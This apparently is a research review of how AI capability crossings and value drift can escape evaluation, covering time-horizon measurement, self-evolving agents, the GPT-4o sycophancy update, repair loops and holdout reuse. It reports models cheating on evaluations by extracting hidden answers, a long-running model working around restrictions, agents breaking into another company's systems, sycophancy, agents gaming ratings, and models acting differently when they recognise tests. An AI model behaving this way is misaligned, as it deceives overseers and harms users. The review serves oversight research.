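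Forecasts have missed some large gains. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns tasks that a model has to solve without writing out its reasoning, an ability that matters for safety because OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their written reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that the no-CoT time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They put Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Because Astra had nearly reached the limit of their test, their full range is 8 minutes to an hour, but even the bottom of that range is above the 2028 figure.

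In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyberattacks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

On 1 December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. Solving the test for the first time shows that the models can do something new, but not whether the underlying skill improved suddenly or gradually.

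Measurement error can also look like a jump in capability. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Steady growth with an 89-day doubling time would have produced 1.6x. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the difference between 1.6x and 2x could easily be noise.

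### When models outgrow the test

To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Its set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take at least 8 hours, METR timed people completing only 5 and relied on estimates for the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

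Near that limit, small changes in method make a large difference to the estimate. METR fits a curve that predicts how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When it altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the original curve slope more gently, which raised its estimate for long tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects this is because a few tasks can strongly affect the result, since Opus 4.6 did especially well on one group of public tasks.

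In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
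| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust, but it still concluded from other OpenAI test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but an evaluator who relies on the trend to interpret an unreliable test is less likely to notice when a model departs from the trend.

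AISI has reached a similar limit. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks on every attempt, even with the restricted token budget. Without the restriction, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

A test with a low ceiling still works for a threshold below that ceiling. METR's tasks could show that a model had passed a threshold of 8 hours, but not that it remained below a threshold of 40 hours. A relative criterion works less well, because it can't separate two models that both score close to 100%. Harder tests would help, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

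### How a crossing could go unnoticed

A model could be in use above a capability threshold without the developer knowing if three things happened together:

1. Its capability grew by more than the safety buffer between two full evaluations.
2. The gate and other interim checks didn't reveal the crossing.
3. People used the model, inside or outside the company, before the next full evaluation.

The developer would then be protecting the model with safeguards meant for a less capable one.

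Given the growth rates above, the first premise is plausible for a buffer of 2x or 3x, and for a larger one if the last evaluation missed much of the model's ability. It is much less plausible for a model that starts far below the threshold.

The second is plausible because a gate may not test for the dangerous ability at all, and other interim evidence can be weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's conclusion may still be right, but a weak argument for it leaves more room for a crossing to go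 unnoticed.

Developers use models before releasing them, as the third premise requires. According to The Indian Express, unreleased models caused the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. These self-reports are poor evidence of how much the model helped, but they show that people were relying on it for their work.

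A developer can use the trend in capability to choose a buffer, but has to add a margin in case the trend changes. Critics could argue that progress is predictable enough to plan for, since exponential curves have fitted METR's data well for years and, before Mythos Preview, leaving any single model out of AISI's calculation kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But a developer using AISI's November 2025 estimate of 8 months would have thought a 1.7x buffer was enough for six months. At the revised doubling time of 4.7 months, it would have lasted three and a half. Experts can also be wrong about acceleration. thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

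Developers can also run cheap tests often between full evaluations. If a reliable test ran every month, an 89-day doubling time would allow only about 1.3x growth between tests. This greatly reduces the danger from steady growth in an ability the test measures well. It helps less if models already score near the test's maximum, or if the test uses a weak harness or contains problems the model has already seen. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. A developer can compensate by setting the alert well below the threshold, but this leads to more false alarms and more full evaluations.

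The next full evaluation will also find the crossing if its test is sound and its criterion is absolute, however gradually the model got there. This limits how long the crossing can go unnoticed, but not how much harm happens in the meantime. If the buffer was 2 and the doubling time is 89 days, the model reaches the threshold after 89 days. It then spends about three months above the threshold before the evaluation at six months begins, and by then it is at twice the threshold. The developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can't recover stolen weights or undo a cyberattack.

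Some harms can happen very quickly. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not then classified any of its models as Critical, the highest threshold, for cybersecurity, so even perfect detection of that threshold would not have prevented the incident.

### OpenAI's cyber classifications in 2026

OpenAI went from its first High classification for cybersecurity to its first Critical one in about seven months.

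| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgement on cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| February | First model treated as High |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna treated as High |
| 7 August | Astra: "cannot rule out" Critical |
| 1 September | Astra meets the Critical threshold |

OpenAI raised the possibility of a Critical model 29 days after publishing its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days.

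Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it built an attack that escaped a protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

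These dates show that a developer can go from one category to the next in little more than one six-month cycle. They can't be used to calculate a doubling time, because High and Critical are broad categories with no fixed numerical distance between them, and OpenAI may have first recognised an ability some time after a model acquired it.

The Astra case also supports frequent testing. OpenAI identified the possible crossing before it released Astra, and announced it the day after reaching its conclusion. If it had waited for a scheduled assessment in the autumn, employees might have used Astra for weeks longer without the stricter controls.

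### Whether a developer has found a crossing late

No public case clearly shows a developer discovering long afterward that a model had crossed a threshold, but two cases in 2026 leave the possibility open.

OpenAI has not said when Astra first acquired Critical capabilities. On 7 August it paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, so some work had been going on under weaker ones. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had previously monitored only the training and internal use it considered riskiest. It extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools once it thought the model might be Critical. If Astra had already crossed the threshold by then, OpenAI had been developing it without some of the protections it later considered necessary. The public evidence doesn't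 show whether this happened or, if it did, how long it lasted.

In August, Anthropic didn't believe it had met its threshold for automated research, but in November it said that it had. According to Rodriguez, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress since October 2025 to AI. This suggests that the acceleration was under way long before Anthropic's August report.

That doesn't make the August judgement a mistake, because a change in a trend becomes visible only after enough new models have followed it, and the November filing relied partly on expectations about future models. But if Anthropic did cross the threshold before August, the delay had practical consequences. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic had planned to have stronger protections against theft of its models, and monitoring of all its internal AI development, in place by the time it crossed the threshold.

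## How values and behaviour change over repeated training

Values rarely have an agreed limit like a capability threshold, so researchers mostly study value drift by comparing a model's behaviour before and after a series of changes. Most of their experiments use small models and short series, and few include a gate that could block a bad update.

Some experiments retrain a model's weights, while others leave the weights alone and let an agent rewrite its own harness, for example by saving notes for later tasks. Changes to the harness are easier to repair, because a person can read a saved note and delete it but can't do the same with a change to the weights.

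### Self-training that changes the weights

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves without close supervision. They use "misevolution" for cases in which this leads to unintended and sometimes harmful results, and they tested four routes by which it can happen:

- Model: the agent retrains its own weights on problems it has made up or chosen.
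- Memory: the agent stores past experience and consults it in later tasks.
- Tools: the agent writes small programs, or takes them from the internet, and reuses them.
- Workflow: an optimiser rearranges the steps in which the agent calls its model.

Only the model route changes the weights. The main experiments on this route used Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model alternately invents coding problems and solves them, while a computer runs the code to check the answers. Shao and colleagues used four tests to compare four models trained this way with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models they started from. Three of the tests measure how often a model responds safely to harmful requests, and the fourth, RedCode-Gen, measures how often it refuses to write malware.

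| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

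All 14 scores fell, although the models had trained only on coding problems with no openly harmful content. HarmBench has 400 requests, so a loss of 4.5 points could be partly chance. SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000, and even the smallest loss on it is over ten standard errors. That rules out luck in the choice of requests, though a second training run might have given a different result.

These models were not very safe to begin with. A base model hasn't had the training that normally teaches a chatbot to refuse, and the 7-billion-parameter base model already handled about a third of HarmBench requests unsafely. The results may therefore not generalise well to commercial models with extensive safety training. However, Shao and colleagues did find that safety declined in one larger model with such training, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, after it learned from planning tasks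 in environments generated by a language model.

To see when safety declines, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero again on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 training steps and measured HarmBench safety every 10 steps. The smoothed curves slope downwards, and the researchers conclude that the damage is cumulative, with each step contributing to "a gradual but persistent erosion". This is the closest that published experiments come to showing steady drift in the weights. But it covers only two models, and smoothing can make an uneven decline look gradual.

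This experiment had no gate, and one that compared neighbouring versions might have missed the decline. If the 7-billion-parameter base model lost its 4.5 points evenly over 200 steps, its score fell by about 0.2 points every 10 steps, which is less than one request out of 400.

SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, also retrained its weights. It chose its own training tasks, concentrating on its recent failures. On RiOSWorld, a safety test for such agents, the share of cases in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. In one example, a user asked it to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. The original agent refused, but the retrained one began the task. The rate rose from 18% to 71% in cases involving phishing websites, but fell from 44% to 13% in cases involving CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep automated programs out).

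Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is shallow and easily worn away, and that repeated practice at reaching goals crowds out caution. Both explanations fit the results, but the experiments don't test them.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Harness changes can produce much larger effects in fewer rounds. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model practise on ordinary software problems for three rounds and then summarise what had worked. With those summaries in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of malware requests, down from 99.4%, and successfully carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%. It neither refused nor successfully carried out the remaining quarter. Its weights did not change, so deleting the summaries should restore the old behaviour.

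Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a customer service simulation, the researchers tested an agent on ten requests after every ten rounds of conversation. Its behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds, so a full evaluation at that point would have revealed no problem, but it had collapsed by round 60. The researchers found in the logs that, between those two tests, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. It then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

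The workflow experiment shows that reviewers can't always catch a harmful change by reading the harness. An optimiser spent 20 iterations improving how an agent solved coding problems, and settled on making three attempts and selecting the best. A reviewer would have seen nothing suspicious in this workflow, which is sensible for ordinary problems. But for malware requests, the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was also the most harmful. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

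Results for the tool route are harder to interpret as drift. Shao and colleagues found that agents built on eight leading models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average when they created a tool for one task and reused it in another that called for more care. But they don't report a comparable rate without the reuse, so the unsafe behaviour may be a constant weakness of the models.

The tasks an agent practises on also affect its behaviour. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested agents that save reusable skills, including some learned while handling malicious tasks. Saving skills made the agents more useful on harmless tasks in 15 of 21 settings and more harmful on malicious ones in 17. A single successful attempt can produce a skill that contains both a useful procedure and an unsafe step. If the gate measures only usefulness, it will accept both.

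*SEABench* (2026) similarly found that agents that had adapted themselves failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for agents that hadn't. The self-adapted agents also completed more tasks in all but one of the combinations tested. The benchmark deliberately puts agents under pressure to please users, so failures are probably less common in normal use.

### SAHOO's measure of drift from the first version

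None of the loops above included a running measure of how far the agent had changed. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) calculate one after every cycle by comparing the current model with the initial one. They chose the initial model as the reference because it gives a cumulative measure, and because large swings between neighbouring cycles could otherwise hide a long-term trend.

Their Goal Drift Index combines four differences between the first output and the current one:

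GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

The semantic part compares the meaning of the two texts, using numerical representations from the model. The distributional part compares the spread of recent outputs with the spread at the start. The structural part uses features such as length and layout, and the lexical part uses word frequencies. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights using examples that people had labelled as drift or not drift, and raise an alarm when the index passes 0.44.

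In each cycle of the study by Sahoo and colleagues, the model answers a problem, a program scores the answer and writes a prompt that points out its faults, and the model tries again. They call the result an improved model, but they describe no update to the weights, so no retraining seems to be involved. They measured how answers change under repeated revision.

The researchers ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for up to 20 cycles on each of 189 tasks. Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 on coding and from 0.689 to 0.805 on mathematics, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 on a test of truthfulness. The index climbed at first and levelled off after three to five cycles, with averages between 0.32 and 0.35. All 170 violations of the researchers' rules occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications.

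It's hard to tell how much the safeguards contributed, because there was no run without them. A task also stops when its index passes the threshold, which by itself helps keep the averages low. The paper is also inconsistent in places, giving the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer as both 27.5% and 91.5%. Only the higher figure matches the stated count of 173 out of 189.

Sahoo and colleagues are also too optimistic in claiming that, if quality has no overall trend, expected drift grows at most with the square root of the number of cycles. Their derivation adds up the absolute size of every change, so changes in opposite directions can't cancel, and it supports only a limit that grows in proportion to the number of cycles.

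The index measures changes in text, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in values. The text may change a lot, and count as drift, when a model replaces a broken program with a working one, but it hardly changes when the model makes a true sentence false by inserting "not". A developer using such an index would also need to test the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses a harmful request or respects a user's limits.

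### Changes that pass alone and fail together

Drift scores and gates usually classify each update on its own as acceptable or not, but two acceptable updates can still be dangerous in combination. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent with a rule that members of an authorised group may use any listed bank account. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

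To test whether this happens in practice, they took updates that existing methods had produced for an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. The underlying model was always Qwen3-32B with fixed weights. For each pair of updates, they tested four versions of the agent: the original, one with the first update, one with the second, and one with both. A pair was eligible only if the first three versions were safe and each update left the agent able to do its task. For groups of three updates, they tested all eight possible versions, and every version except the full combination had to pass.

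| Test set | Eligible pairs | Pairs unsafe only together | Eligible triples | Triples unsafe only together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The researchers excluded updates that an attacker had designed, so nobody planted these failures. But the rates depend heavily on how the test cases are constructed, and Zhang and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate how common such failures are. The 18.2% figure comes from only 11 eligible pairs, so it is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%.

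A developer who accepts one change at a time has some protection, because the second candidate already contains the first change and the gate tests them together. But the gate will catch the failure only if one of its tasks involves both changes. In a further experiment, a method that re-evaluates the whole harness after each update still let through 6 of the 22 failures on AgentDojo.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten saved items in each of three components, there are 300 possible pairs from different components and 1,000 triples. One more item adds 120 combinations. Checking every action as the agent works missed one of the 22 failures but added 104 seconds per task. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that maps which items could interact and runs a check only when all the items in a listed combination are in use. It missed two failures and added about 33 seconds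 per task.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The compositional experiments leave the weights fixed, but a similar problem may have occurred when OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised that this could endanger people who had mental health problems or relied emotionally on the model.

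OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to training separately, combines them, and then evaluates the combined model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

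The combined model went through several checks before release:

- Automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.
- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

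No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. The metrics were favourable, but a few testers were uneasy about the update. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check on this change because the new reward favoured answers that users liked, and the trial measured, among other things, whether users liked the answers. If people enjoy being agreed with, the same bias affects both the reward and the trial.

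OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. This was a harness change to compensate for a fault in the weights. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed a very large number of people to the fault.

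This case is good evidence that a developer's usual release checks can let through a harmful change in values. It is weaker evidence that the changes combined to cause the problem, because OpenAI said only that each "may have played a part" and published no test that removed them one by one. It also doesn't show drift building up over many iterations. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, but it compared the faulty version with the one before it and didn't say whether earlier updates had already made the model somewhat more agreeable.

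Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement. This response is reasonable, but it relies on testers noticing a difference, which is harder when a model changes a little each month than when it changes abruptly.

### A persistent model that exposed a gap in the tests

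Behaviour can also get worse because a model has become more capable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on one problem for very long periods. During monitored use by a limited group of employees, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured. When it met a restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user. In some cases each action looked acceptable, but the whole sequence led to something that nobody would have approved.

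OpenAI suspended access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and trained the model to do better. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low in severity. It then restored limited access.

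It's hard to tell whether this model's values had drifted. The older models might have been just as willing to get around a restriction but too quick to give up. On a short test, a model that complies with a restriction can produce the same result as one that fails to find a way around it. A safety score can therefore stay constant while the model's behaviour becomes more dangerous.

The refusal rates, attack success rates and drift scores from the other experiments also record behaviour under particular conditions. They are useful evidence about values, but a developer can't assume the model will behave the same way when it has more time or better tools.

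### Training that repairs behaviour

Repeated training doesn't have to make a model less safe. In *SafeEvolve*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a loop that rewards safety as well as completed tasks. The loop first revises an agent's safety instructions and skills one component at a time. It tests each revision against the version it came from on the same tasks, and accepts the revision only if it scores higher by a set amount without becoming worse on safety, usefulness or quality of execution. The loop then trains the model's weights so that the model uses the revised instructions and skills well.

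A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's refusal rate on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, rose from 29% to 84%. On AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, the share of successful attacks fell from 2.4% to 0.8%, while the agent completed slightly more of its legitimate tasks. Whether repeated updates cause the decline that Shao and colleagues measured therefore depends on what the training rewards and what the gate checks.

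The most extensive evidence on repair comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to repair ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The main experiments used open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

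Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code, partly to make sure the agent wasn't training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the target model, and a separate program scored the result.

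For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five tests. For two tests, the geometric mean is the square root of the product, so closing 90% of one gap and 10% of the other gives 30%, compared with 50% for an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero. This scoring made it hard to succeed by fitting a single test. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one test, the gains didn't carry over to others.

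For all ten problems, the best method also improved the target's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the original model in almost every comparison in simulated conversations of up to five turns. A gate rejected any method that clearly reduced scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gate protects only what it measures.

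In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap, so it mitigated the problem without eliminating it. Monitoring also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result.

In an experiment closer to what a developer would need in a real series of models, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some safety training but not most of it. The agent worked on all ten problems together, because fixing one can make another worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% in an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This version needed only about 2,400 training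 examples. The comparison somewhat overstates the agent's success, because the agent had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

All of these repairs depended on knowing what to fix. The GPT-4o update might have suited this kind of repair once users had noticed the sycophancy, but before release there was no test to optimise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much safety research involves questions whose answers people can't reliably judge. If automated researchers make systematic mistakes on those questions and nobody notices, developers could wrongly conclude that the next model is safe.

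Chen and colleagues see a related problem in how long repairs take to test. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, as with OpenAI's persistent model, so testing a single repair could take much longer. Safety might then improve more slowly than capability, because work on capability usually gets quicker feedback.

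### Whether repairs last

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so developers can't use the study to predict how a repaired model will behave several iterations later. There is reason to expect the repairs to weaken somewhat, because later training changes the same weights and may reward behaviour that the repair discouraged. A repair that used a few thousand examples could be especially vulnerable if much longer training follows, though that is also untested.

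OpenAI saw no serious attempt by its persistent model to get around the new safeguards in the several weeks after restoring access. This is encouraging, but the model was being monitored, and the result doesn't show whether the repair will last when OpenAI next retrains the model.

The repairs that Shao and colleagues tried were only partly successful, even at first. A short round of safety training raised the 7-billion-parameter base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering about 72% of the drop from the original 64.0%. Instructing the coding agent with the memory problem to treat old experience as reference material and make its own decision raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

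Partial repairs can still be enough if the developer measures the loss from the first version of the model. Suppose that every iteration lowers the model's score by 4.5 points and every repair recovers 72% of the loss it targets. If each repair targets only the loss from the latest iteration, about 1.25 points are left unrepaired each time, and the model is about 12.5 points worse after ten iterations. If each repair targets the total loss since the first version, the remaining loss levels off at about 1.7 points. The real numbers would vary between iterations, and older losses might be harder to recover than this assumes.

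A developer also doesn't need a repair to last if it can repeat the repair after every update. The methods that Chen and colleagues found are programs that a developer can rerun, and each took only about half an hour on one GPU in the small-model experiments. The developer would have to check each time that the method still works on the new version and hasn't made another behaviour worse. To find out how long repairs last without being repeated, researchers could put a repaired model and an unrepaired copy through the same ten ordinary updates and test both after each one. If the gap between them closed after two or three updates, the developer would know how often to repeat the repair.

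## What repeated use does to the tests themselves

When a developer tests every update on the same set of prompts, the set gradually becomes a worse guide to a model's behaviour, even if nobody trains on it.

### The luckiest of many candidates

Suppose a developer trains 20 candidates that each truly refuse 95% of harmful requests. The developer tests them all on the same 1,000 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. The standard error of each score is 0.7 points, so some candidates score above 95% by luck. The best of the 20 will score about 96.2% on average, although it is no safer than the other 19. With 1,000 candidates, the best score will be about 97.1%. On new prompts, the selected candidate's expected score is 95%.

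More prompts reduce this effect. With 10,000 prompts, the best of 20 candidates scores about 95.4% and the best of 1,000 about 95.7%. These figures assume that the candidates' errors are independent. Candidates trained from the same model tend to fail on the same prompts, so their scores differ less by chance and picking the highest inflates the result less. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the inflation is about half as large.

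If the winner becomes the current version and the gate reuses the same prompts, its lucky score will mostly carry over, because it will get most of the same prompts right again. An equally safe candidate that fails on different prompts then looks about a point worse and may be blocked, while one that inherits the lucky answers passes. Over several rounds, the surviving versions come to fit those 1,000 prompts through selection alone.

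### When scores guide the next attempt

Luck is fairly easy to allow for if the developer chooses every candidate before seeing any scores. To keep the scores of k candidates within ε of their true values with probability 1 − δ, a standard bound requires this many prompts:

n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 1 point and 95% confidence, one candidate needs about 18,400 prompts and 1,000 candidates need about 53,000.

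But developers usually look at the scores, change the training and try again, so each new candidate depends on how earlier ones did on the test. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains that the bound then no longer applies. The paper studies the leaderboards of Kaggle, a machine learning competition website where teams submit entries repeatedly and see a score each time. With ordinary scoring, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 times as many submissions can mean 10 times the error.

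Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how this happens with simulated data. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 attributes each and labelled them at random, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They used half the examples for training and kept the other half as a holdout set for testing. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both halves, even though the analyst had used the holdout only to check individual attributes.

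A safety team could make the same mistake by keeping every small change to the training data that raises the refusal score. But heavy reuse doesn't always cause much overfitting. Blum and Hardt found little in real submissions to a Kaggle competition, where the public leaderboard's errors were generally no larger than chance would produce.

### Two ways to reuse a test more safely

Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through a program, which works as follows:

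1. The analyst submits something to measure, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The program measures it on both the training data and the holdout.
3. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, such as 1 point, the program returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout result with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

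The program also adds noise to the threshold. With high probability, every answer is then within a chosen margin of the true value until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout estimated the classifier's accuracy to within about 4 points.

The proven guarantee needs far more data than most safety tests contain. With the constants in the proof, giving 1,000 answers accurate to within 5 points at 95% confidence, with a budget of 10, would take about 69 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings in their experiment and say the proof's values aren't meant for direct use.

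They also analyse tests that return only pass or fail. If a rule allows at most two failures among the first 99 candidates, their results can form only about 5,000 different sequences, which limits how much a developer can learn about the test. The chance of a misleading result on the next candidate is then at most about 5,000 times what it would be on fresh data, so a chance of one in a million would rise to at most about 0.5%. Allowing a third failure raises that limit to about 16%. A pass-or-fail test that hides its scores and prompts therefore stays reliable for longer, but it gives the developer less information about what to fix.

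Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is 1 point, there can be only about 100 improvements between 0% and 100%, however many entries a team submits. For k submissions and n test examples, the error in the published best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes eight times as much data. No method can do better than the order of √(log(k)/n), even if the team fixes all its submissions in advance.

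The protection weakens if several teams share a test. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten teams inside a company could need ten times as many prompts as one team.

The Ladder's guarantee covers the best score so far, and the Ladder gives no separate score to a submission that doesn't improve on it. This suits a competition better than a safety gate, which has to establish whether a particular candidate has become worse. Thresholdout suits a gate better because it can check any measurement.

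### What neither method can guarantee

Both methods assume that the test examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that the developer wants the average result over it. These assumptions hold less well as users' requests change, and they fail more seriously when a model behaves differently because it is being tested.

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 94% when it doesn't. If it recognises 2% of test cases, it scores 94.1%. A later version with the same two refusal rates scores 95.0% if it recognises 20%. Both versions still refuse 94% in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. The apparent 0.9-point gain is enough to hide two iterations of the 0.4-point decline in the worked example.

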